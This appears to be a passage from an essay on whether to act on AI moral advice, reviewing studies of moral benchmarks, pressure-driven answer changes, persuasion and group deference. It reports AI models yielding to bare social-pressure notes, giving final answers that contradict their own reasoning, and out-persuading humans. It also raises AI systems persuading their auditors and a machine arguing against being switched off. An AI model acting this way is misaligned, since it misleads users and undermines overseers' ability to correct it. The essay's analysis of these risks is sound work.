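Some earlier tests measured how good the answers seem to people. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites 2025 work by Dillion and colleagues, which found that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. But an adviser who writes well and shares her readers' mistakes will also seem good to them, because they will count those mistakes as correct answers.

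Zhu and Lazar's own study reworks MoReBench, a test that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each of its moral dilemmas, philosophers listed points that a good analysis should cover, such as naming the people affected. Language models then wrote analyses, and another model checked them against the lists. Even the strongest models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because a good analysis doesn't mention everything relevant. They asked models to write their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas. The table compares the two tasks for five of the seven models.

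| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's list | Score for the model's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the lists of 11 models, and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists. They argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the test's own rules. After GPT-5.4 rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

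These results measure agreement with philosophers about which considerations are relevant. They are good evidence that models seldom overlook something important, but they don't show which models judge well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but that probably doesn't make it the better moral adviser. Howell's Sam, who has written dissertations for and against utilitarianism, could also list every consideration on both sides and still not know what to do.

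Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't test whether a model's final recommendation follows from its reasoning. No people wrote analyses for comparison, so we can't tell whether 70 per cent is better or worse than a thoughtful person would manage. The higher scores after the rewriting are even harder to interpret, because more general criteria are easier to meet and GPT-5.4 rewrote a test that it also took. The newest models in the study were current in the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better or worse.

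Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how models' verdicts change with the details of a case. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save his hostages. They also wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the models tended to keep the rule. In the new versions, nearly all the models became more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

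A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found similar shifts. But people's answers shifted most when someone close to them was in danger (12 points) and least when the survey spelled out the benefits (8 points), whereas spelling out the benefits shifted most models' answers the most. The models' verdicts on the original dilemmas also often differed from people's. Sauter and Schirmer report one well-matched model from each of six developers, and these agreed with the survey on 35 to 65 per cent of the dilemmas.

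None of this shows who was right. Many people think it matters morally whether a hostage is your daughter, so a model that responds to this isn't necessarily inconsistent, and one that responds as people do may share their mistake. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model ought to be, but they could turn the sensitivity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, up or down by adjusting its internal activity while it was answering. This is a problem for anyone who has built up a record of an AI adviser's verdicts, because a developer who changes the system may make that record out of date. Eleanor's friend may change her moral outlook too, but is unlikely to do so as suddenly.

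Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, come closest to measuring correctness. They used 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a collection with an answer key, and 1,000 factual questions. Before each question they put a note claiming that experts or most people favoured one of the two possible answers. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and several smaller ones, and collected 972,000 responses.

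On factual questions, the strongest notes led models to correct a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and to abandon a right one 32 per cent of the time. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions. The models yielded more often to both kinds of pressure when asked to reason before answering, and less often when told not to conform to outside opinion.

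Their conclusion is doubtful because the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3 per cent of the time before they saw any notes, no better than guessing. If a model's answers have nothing to do with the key, helpful and harmful notes both just contradict what it said, and there is no reason to expect it to follow one kind more often. GPT-4o's chance-level performance is also surprising, since the questions include everyday morality, and it may have more to do with how the questions were set up than with the model's moral judgment. Kim and Flanigan don't claim that the key gives the moral truth.

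The study does show that many models' moral answers are easy to change. When their answers matched the key, GPT-4o gave them up 13 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 68 per cent. If Nguyen is right, a good judge should become less confident on hearing that experts disagree, so it is reasonable to yield sometimes. But these notes gave no evidence beyond the bare claim. If a person tells a chatbot that everyone she knows thinks she should report her neighbour, and then asks whether she should, the chatbot may repeat their opinion and she may mistake it for an independent one.

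Inconsistency can show that an adviser is unreliable even when nobody knows the right answers. Kim and Flanigan cite 2025 work by Cheung and colleagues, who found that the framing of a yes-or-no question can flip a language model's moral decision. If a model gives opposite verdicts on the same case, one of them must be wrong. A model that did this on 30 per cent of questions could be right at most 85 per cent of the time, averaged over the two framings. But consistency doesn't show that an adviser is reliable, since a model that approved of everything would be perfectly consistent.

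So these studies don't establish whether any AI system is right about morality more or less often than the people who might consult it. To find out, researchers would need questions whose answers people agree on, and nobody needs advice on most of those. They could use questions that were once disputed but are now settled, such as slavery, but the answers are already in the human writing that language models are trained on. Comparing several models with one another, as with the three editors, wouldn't be a safe test either, because models trained on much the same writing will probably share many of their mistakes.

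### Sincerity

Even a very good judge is of little use to you if she doesn't tell you what she thinks. Howell calls the danger of manipulation a bit of a red herring. He says that even if a brain scan could reveal what someone really thought about a moral question, it would still seem problematic to adopt her view. He is right that insincerity doesn't explain the unease about taking moral beliefs on trust, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding what to do. Suppose an adviser's opinions are right 90 per cent of the time, but one time in five she tells you the opposite of what she thinks. Then what she tells you will be right only 74 per cent of the time.

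AI systems can also give answers that conflict with their own reasoning. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which a model wrote out its reasoning and then followed a misleading note. In about 35 per cent of the factual cases and 16 per cent of the moral ones, the conclusion of the reasoning matched the answer key, but the final answer contradicted it. In one factual case, a model wrote that turning up the volume changes a sound's amplitude and not its frequency, concluded that option B was wrong, but then answered B.

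Someone who saw only the answer would have been told the opposite of what the reasoning supported, though nothing shows that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Reading the reasoning doesn't always help either, because in about 82 per cent of the moral cases the note had already influenced the reasoning, so there was no conflict for a reader to notice.

An adviser's good record is some protection against insincerity, because her lies count against it along with her mistakes. But people often lie selectively. Suppose the friend whom Tom and Sara ask about the wedding money is a caterer who hopes to get the job. She may have given them honest advice about everything else for ten years, but that would be little evidence of whether she is being honest now. People who consult an AI system could be in the same position if the company that runs it stands to gain from a particular answer. Tom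 and Sara might do better to ask someone who has nothing to gain, even if that person is a slightly worse judge.

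## When to act on an AI's ethical verdict

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system judges moral questions better than the people who consult it, so the case for deferring is easier to state for a hypothetical system that does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses machines far more intelligent than humans and proposes a principle of epistemic deference. As stated on the EA Forum, the principle is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

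This is a principle about belief, and it isn't specifically about morality. It needs several additions before it tells Eleanor to give up meat on a superintelligence's word:

1. The machine's beliefs are more likely to be true than Eleanor's.
2. This includes its beliefs about right and wrong.
3. It tells her what it believes.
4. She has good reason to think that all this is so.
5. Other things being equal, she ought to choose the act with the smallest expected wrong.
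6. So, since giving up meat wrongs nobody, she ought to give it up if the machine tells her that eating it is wrong.

Bostrom's principle supplies only step 1. Step 2 assumes that moral truths exist and that intelligence helps to find them. A superintelligent version of Howell's Urkel, who has no moral intuitions, might only work out the implications of its principles faster. But a lot of bad moral judgment comes from getting the facts wrong, favouring oneself or losing track of an argument. A machine that avoided these faults could be right more often than Eleanor without any special moral insight, though she would then be deferring to it partly on empirical matters.

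Step 3 is a bigger problem, because a machine could know what is right and not care, just as a poisoner could know as much about medicine as a doctor and still want to do harm. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sums up Bostrom's own warning that there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share our goals or values. If a machine that didn't share them told us it would be wrong to switch it off, its superior grasp of ethics would give us little reason to leave it on.

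Step 4 becomes harder as the AI gets better. If the AI were right about something that nearly everyone gets wrong, its verdict would at first look like a mistake. A planter in 1820, for example, would probably have taken an abolitionist's opinions as evidence of poor judgment.

Step 5 takes Eleanor from belief to action. It is Enoch's first premise, adjusted for how serious each wrong is. It also lets her follow the machine without adopting its opinion, as a pessimist would prefer. But she would find it hard to stay undecided, just as she would with a friend who is nearly always right.

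### Whether a machine can be a moral adviser at all

Robert Sparrow objects to taking moral advice from machines, regardless of how often they are right. Nikolaj Møller sets out the objection in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Sparrow thinks we should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, who is wise, compassionate and trustworthy and can stand behind their words. He thinks we recognise these qualities through a person's face, body language and tone of voice, which machines lack, so we can never say that a machine has moral authority.

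Møller replies with counterexamples. We often judge from a book that its author is wise. We would listen to a paralysed veteran who spoke through a synthetic voice. Henry is painfully shy, stutters, and has no authority in his church. But his family know that he is a superb judge of Christian morality, and they mostly follow his advice. Møller concludes that good judgment is what matters, and that it is reasonable to follow an AI that judges better than we do.

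Henry's case shows that a good judge needn't have an authoritative manner. But Sparrow's idea of standing behind one's words may still hold. Henry sees his sister every Sunday, so if he gives her bad advice about her marriage, he will have to face her. That gives him a reason to be careful that a chatbot lacks. This accountability is probably best understood as evidence of an adviser's likely reliability, and other evidence could replace it.

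Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, think that deferring to a language model is particularly inappropriate because it produces statistically likely text without any concern for truth or other values. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and we rely on it because it is usually right. The argument is stronger when we don't know how often the adviser has been right, because we can't presume that a language model has at least tried to answer the question, as we can with a friend.

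Anyone who acts on an AI's verdict is also solely responsible for the act, like McMyler's driver who relies on his GPS device. Møller agrees that we are responsible for what we do even if we do it because an AI told us to.

### Advisers that apply your values and advisers that make you think

Proposals for artificial moral advisors, AI systems built or used to tell people what they morally ought to do, differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, report that Dietrich went furthest, arguing in 2001 that machines will become so much better than us at moral reasoning that we should let them multiply and eventually overtake us. Gips had suggested more modestly in 1995 that tireless and impartial machines could guide human decisions.

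Later proposals give the user's own values a larger role. In 2015, Savulescu and Maslen described a system that would start from the user's ranking of her values, monitor her body, state of mind and surroundings, and warn her when something was likely to impair her judgment. In Giubilini and Savulescu's 2018 version, the user chooses a moral framework, and the system recommends what to do based on it. It also points out her biases and warns her when she is about to miss a goal she has set. Moral experts would build in some constraints beforehand so that nobody could set it up to give immoral advice.

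An AI that weighs a user's own values is close to Howell's example of the priest who does this for a man, so it should trouble a pessimist less than a machine that supplied new values. But Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that it helps only people whose values are already right. They add that users may feel their moral work is done once they have set the system up, and may then follow its advice without seeing how it connects with their values.

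The objection is at least as strong when the aim is to avoid doing wrong. If a planter in 1820 had entered his own values into the system, it would have helped him act on them more consistently, which would not have helped his slaves. The experts' constraints might have stopped him, but only if the experts were better judges than he was, and someone would have had to choose those experts.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer what they call inspiration machines to authority machines. In their example, Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining by telling her, so that she takes his word for it, or by pointing at the window, so that she sees for herself. An authority machine would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza, while an inspiration machine might ask her why someone would choose it over the steak, or describe a principle that her answers seem to rely on. They think the best existing model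 is Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, which questions users instead of directing them.

An inspiration machine doesn't have to be sincere or expert. For example, Rahij and Sonja have a running joke in which each accuses the other of messing up the statistics in a new paper. One day Rahij's joke prompts Sonja to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. The joke had no connection to whether the draft contained a mistake, but Sonja still learned from it because she could check the draft herself. If moral reasons work in the same way, someone who asks an AI for reasons doesn't need steps 3 and 4 of the argument for deferring.

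The paper concedes that an adviser's credentials still matter to some extent. If Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks Sonja whether she ran the right tests, she has good reason to check, but if Rahij asks, she will probably laugh. So people must take an AI's ethical verdict seriously enough to think about it, but not so seriously that they simply accept it.

They also judge these machines by whether they improve people's motives, and explicitly not by whether users end up doing the right thing. But a tenant who may lose her home today will care a good deal about whether her landlord does the right thing. An authority machine with a good record could be better for her, even if the landlord learned nothing from it.

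It is also uncertain whether an inspiration machine would make anyone a better judge. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention professional Go players whose play improved after they saw how AI systems approach the game. But a Go player finds out at the end of a game whether a new idea worked, while someone who picks up a new way of thinking about honesty from a chatbot may never find out whether it was an improvement.

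### What people do with an AI's moral advice

People say they would rather get moral advice from a human than from an AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. When 219 people saw some of the dilemmas without any advice, they preferred a human expert to an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6 per cent of the time.

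This preference weakened once people had read the advice. A second group of 211 saw labelled answers from Appiah and GPT-4, and chose Appiah's as more useful 53.2 per cent of the time. A third group of 212 saw the answers without labels and chose his 46.3 per cent of the time. The drop between the first and second groups is hard to interpret, because the researchers asked the first group whom they would rather consult and the second which answer was more useful. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled results measures prejudice against the machine more cleanly, and it is only about seven percentage points.

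In an earlier blind comparison, laypeople preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6 per cent of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy preferred it 55.5 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance. All these figures measure how useful the advice seemed. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah himself attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its finding a "cultural average". If he is right, readers may like the advice partly because it contains the same mistakes they make.

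Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group hiding in a cellar. They then read advice from either a human or an AI adviser. They trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice, and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. Even people who agreed with the AI's advice tended to think they would disagree with it next time.

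They would also blame someone more for following the AI than for following the human adviser. This is one of the few findings in this research about acting on the advice, and it suggests that people are judged more strictly for following a machine's advice.

In the last study, 377 people compared four advisers' views on whether a man should kill one colleague to save others. They put the most trust in an adviser who always opposed the killing, and less in one who opposed it when it would save five people but approved when it would save a thousand. So people may trust an adviser less for changing its verdict, even when the facts have changed in a way that could matter morally. Nearly half of the participants thought an adviser who always approved was the most likely to be an AI.

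People's opinions of AI advisers are a poor guide to how the advice affects them. In Landes, Francis and Everett's first study, 189 people read everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for both sides, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants thought Shields was more reliable, but the advice was no more persuasive under his name. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, whoever they thought had written it.

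In the second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest absurd ones, such as advising someone with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated the absurd version far lower. Yet when both versions then gave the same advice about a dilemma, they changed people's minds equally.

This could mean that people were responding to the reasons and not to the adviser. An experiment tested this by giving 663 people selfish advice in one of three forms: a recommendation with plausible reasons, a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma, or a recommendation with absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selling online, and plausible reasons were no more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved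 answers about 7 points the other way.

Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer to advice when it seems good enough and check it only for obvious faults. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) found something similar in *Justification optional*. Their 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without reasons, whether it came from a chatbot or a human.

The conclusion is plausible, but the laptop case is a weak test of it because participants already knew the main reason for selling online, the extra $100, before they read any advice. Giving reasons might have more effect when those reasons are new to people. The researchers also asked what should be done, so the answers don't show whether participants had come to believe the advice or had only given it some weight in choosing an answer.

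The gap between trust and influence also appears outside Britain, where Landes, Francis and Everett recruited their participants. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still shifted their judgments towards an AI's advice. Labelling advice as AI-generated may not help much either. The Rotterdam School of Management reports a study in which people who received unethical advice from an AI behaved the same whether or not they knew its source.

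### Asking for reasons instead of verdicts

A pessimist would naturally advise people to ask an AI for reasons and then make up their own minds. If Eleanor comes to see what is wrong with eating meat, she isn't deferring, and it doesn't matter whether the AI was sincere. But this works only if she can tell good reasons from bad ones, and she may have asked the AI because she has trouble doing that.

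In Landes, Francis and Everett's study, participants who read plausible reasons were more likely to report rethinking than those who read none, but their answers changed no more than the others' did. Some of them may have deferred while believing that they had weighed the arguments, whereas someone who follows a verdict given without reasons at least knows that she is taking it on trust.

How persuasive a reason is can also have little to do with whether it is good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, had helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid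 preparation. The debaters moved participants' ratings by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results. The AI had been sending messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write about 50 words per message and take a minute and a half over each, as a debater would, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

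Typing speed has no bearing on whether someone is right. If people had agreed because they understood the issue, the extra information might still have helped them. But the AI was arguing for a position the researchers had assigned to it, and 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed that position ended up supporting it. A listener can't easily tell whether she has heard a better argument or just a longer one.

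The effect extends to what people do. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Many of the donors probably did something good, but their being convinced doesn't show that they could explain a week later why they should have given to that charity, or given at all.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and an AI asked for help with a decision may behave differently. But GPT-4o wrote both the selfish and the altruistic advice about the laptop, and both kinds swayed people. At least some of them moved away from the right answer for reasons that seemed good to them.

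Hills's list of abilities is a better test than feeling convinced. Eleanor could close the chat and try to explain to her brother what is wrong with eating meat. She could ask herself what follows for eggs, and how farming would have to change for meat to be acceptable. She could also ask the AI to argue just as hard for the other side. If she finds each case convincing until she reads the next one, she doesn't yet understand the question, and her decision about dinner will depend on how far she trusts the AI.

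An AI's reasons are useful even to someone who acts on its verdict on trust, because some of them are easy to check. If an AI advises against an eviction because the tenant's benefit payment is late through no fault of her own, the landlord can ring the benefits office to confirm this. He would have nothing specific to check if the AI had said only that the eviction was wrong.

### Eleven people and one adviser

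As with the retired editor, an AI adviser can help each person who uses it and still harm them as a group. Suppose eleven people settle a yes-or-no moral question by majority vote. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. If they all instead adopt the verdict of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls slightly, to 90 per cent.

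The loss comes from how many people follow the AI. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, the results are as follows:

| People who vote as the AI advises | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 94.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 94.5% |
| 4 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 91.1% |
| 6 or more | 90.0% |

If one or two of the eleven members follow the AI, the group improves, because a more reliable vote replaces a less reliable one. After that, each extra follower only removes an independent opinion. Once six members follow the AI, it decides every vote. So it can be reasonable for any one member to follow it, but a mistake for most of them to. Members can't tell which situation they are in without knowing what the others are doing.

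The group loses only about two percentage points of accuracy, but it loses more if the AI is less accurate than people think. If the AI is right only 80 per cent of the time, each person still gains by following it, while the majority's accuracy falls from 92 to 80 per cent.

When people decide separately, they make fewer wrong decisions if they follow the AI. Suppose the eleven are landlords in a small town, each deciding whether to evict a tenant who is behind with the rent. On average, 3.3 of them will decide wrongly if they judge for themselves, and 1.1 if they follow the AI. But if they all face the same kind of case and all follow the AI, they will all be wrong one time in ten. If they judged for themselves, that would happen less than once in 500,000 times. Eleven families evicted unjustly may be unable to find other landlords in the town, though one family might.

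Using several AI systems may not help, because they probably share many of their mistakes. A simpler remedy is for each person to write down an answer before asking the AI. The group can vote on those answers, then consider the AI's verdict as one more opinion.

### Which verdicts to act on

Møller's essay for Media Evolution begins with Ann and Greg, a couple in their early thirties who want a child but worry about the environment. They describe their situation to a moral advisor app, which tells them not to have a child. Møller thinks that following the advice could be reasonable if the app's moral judgments are better than theirs, but that hardly anyone would leave such a decision to an app.

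The app has told Ann and Greg not to have a child, and for now they can follow its verdict without making a permanent choice. They can wait a year, read the arguments and ask other people. They would have had much more reason to hesitate if it had told them to go ahead, because they can't undo having a child. But if they are still waiting when they are 45, they will have made a permanent choice on the app's word.

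Reversibility can make a large difference. Suppose a head teacher has heard a serious accusation against a member of staff. An AI's verdict is that she should name him in a letter to parents, and she has reason to think the AI is right 80 per cent of the time in such cases. If wrongly keeping quiet counts as 1 and wrongly naming him counts as 10, then naming him has an expected wrong of 2 and keeping quiet has one of 0.8, so she shouldn't send the letter even though the AI is probably right.

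Suppose instead that it tells her to suspend him on full pay while someone investigates. She can reinstate him if the accusation turns out to be false, so wrongly suspending him might count as only 1. The expected wrong of suspending him is then 0.2, against 0.8 for doing nothing, so she should follow the advice. If children may be in danger tonight, doing nothing could be impossible to undo, which makes the case for acting stronger.

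Vetoes have their own dangers. Users would rarely regret following a system that objected to everything, but they would leave a lot of good undone. A veto can also serve someone else's purposes. If an employee asks her company's chatbot whether to report a fraud and is told that reporting it would be disloyal, she should be more suspicious of that answer than of a go-ahead from the same source.

A standing policy of following an AI needs a stronger justification than following it once. If the AI is wrong about a kind of case, anyone who keeps to the policy will repeat the mistake each time such a case arises, and the developer may change the system without telling anyone. The policy also raises the worries about chronic deference. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that if the machine stops working, a person who relied on it will be no better at judging than before she started, and may be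 worse.

A policy of consulting an AI makes it possible to collect evidence about its reliability. Someone who asks an AI about every difficult tenancy could decide one case in five before looking at its answer, and ask a thoughtful friend about the cases where she and the AI disagree. After a year she would know something about where the AI goes wrong, and she would have kept in practice at making such decisions herself.

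### Letting the AI act

In all these cases, a person decides whether to act on the AI's verdict. An AI that can send emails, move money or lock accounts could act on its own verdict, and the argument from moral risk doesn't automatically justify letting it do so. That argument is that a person should give weight to a better judge. Removing the person is a further choice, and it is more like adopting a policy than taking advice, since whoever makes it may never hear about the individual cases.

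Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a human supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases where some drastic act would be wrong, the AI acting alone will do it 10 times. If the supervisor has to agree first, it will happen 3 times. But in 100 cases where the act is required, it will happen only 63 times instead of 90. So it makes sense to require agreement when acting wrongly would be much worse than failing to act, even though the supervisor is less reliable than the AI.

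Anthropic drew a similar line in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude may object to a task or refuse to take part. But for now, Anthropic wants Claude to all but rule out reporting people's wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, partly because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. An accusation sent to the police or a newspaper is also much harder to take back than a refusal, which usually leaves people free to do the thing themselves or to think again.

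A supervisor's agreement is useful only if she judges for herself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence their auditors. Even if nothing tries to persuade her, a supervisor may look only for obvious faults, as Landes, Francis and Everett think their participants did. If she approves whatever seems good enough, the drastic act will go ahead wrongly nearly 10 times in 100, just as it would without her.
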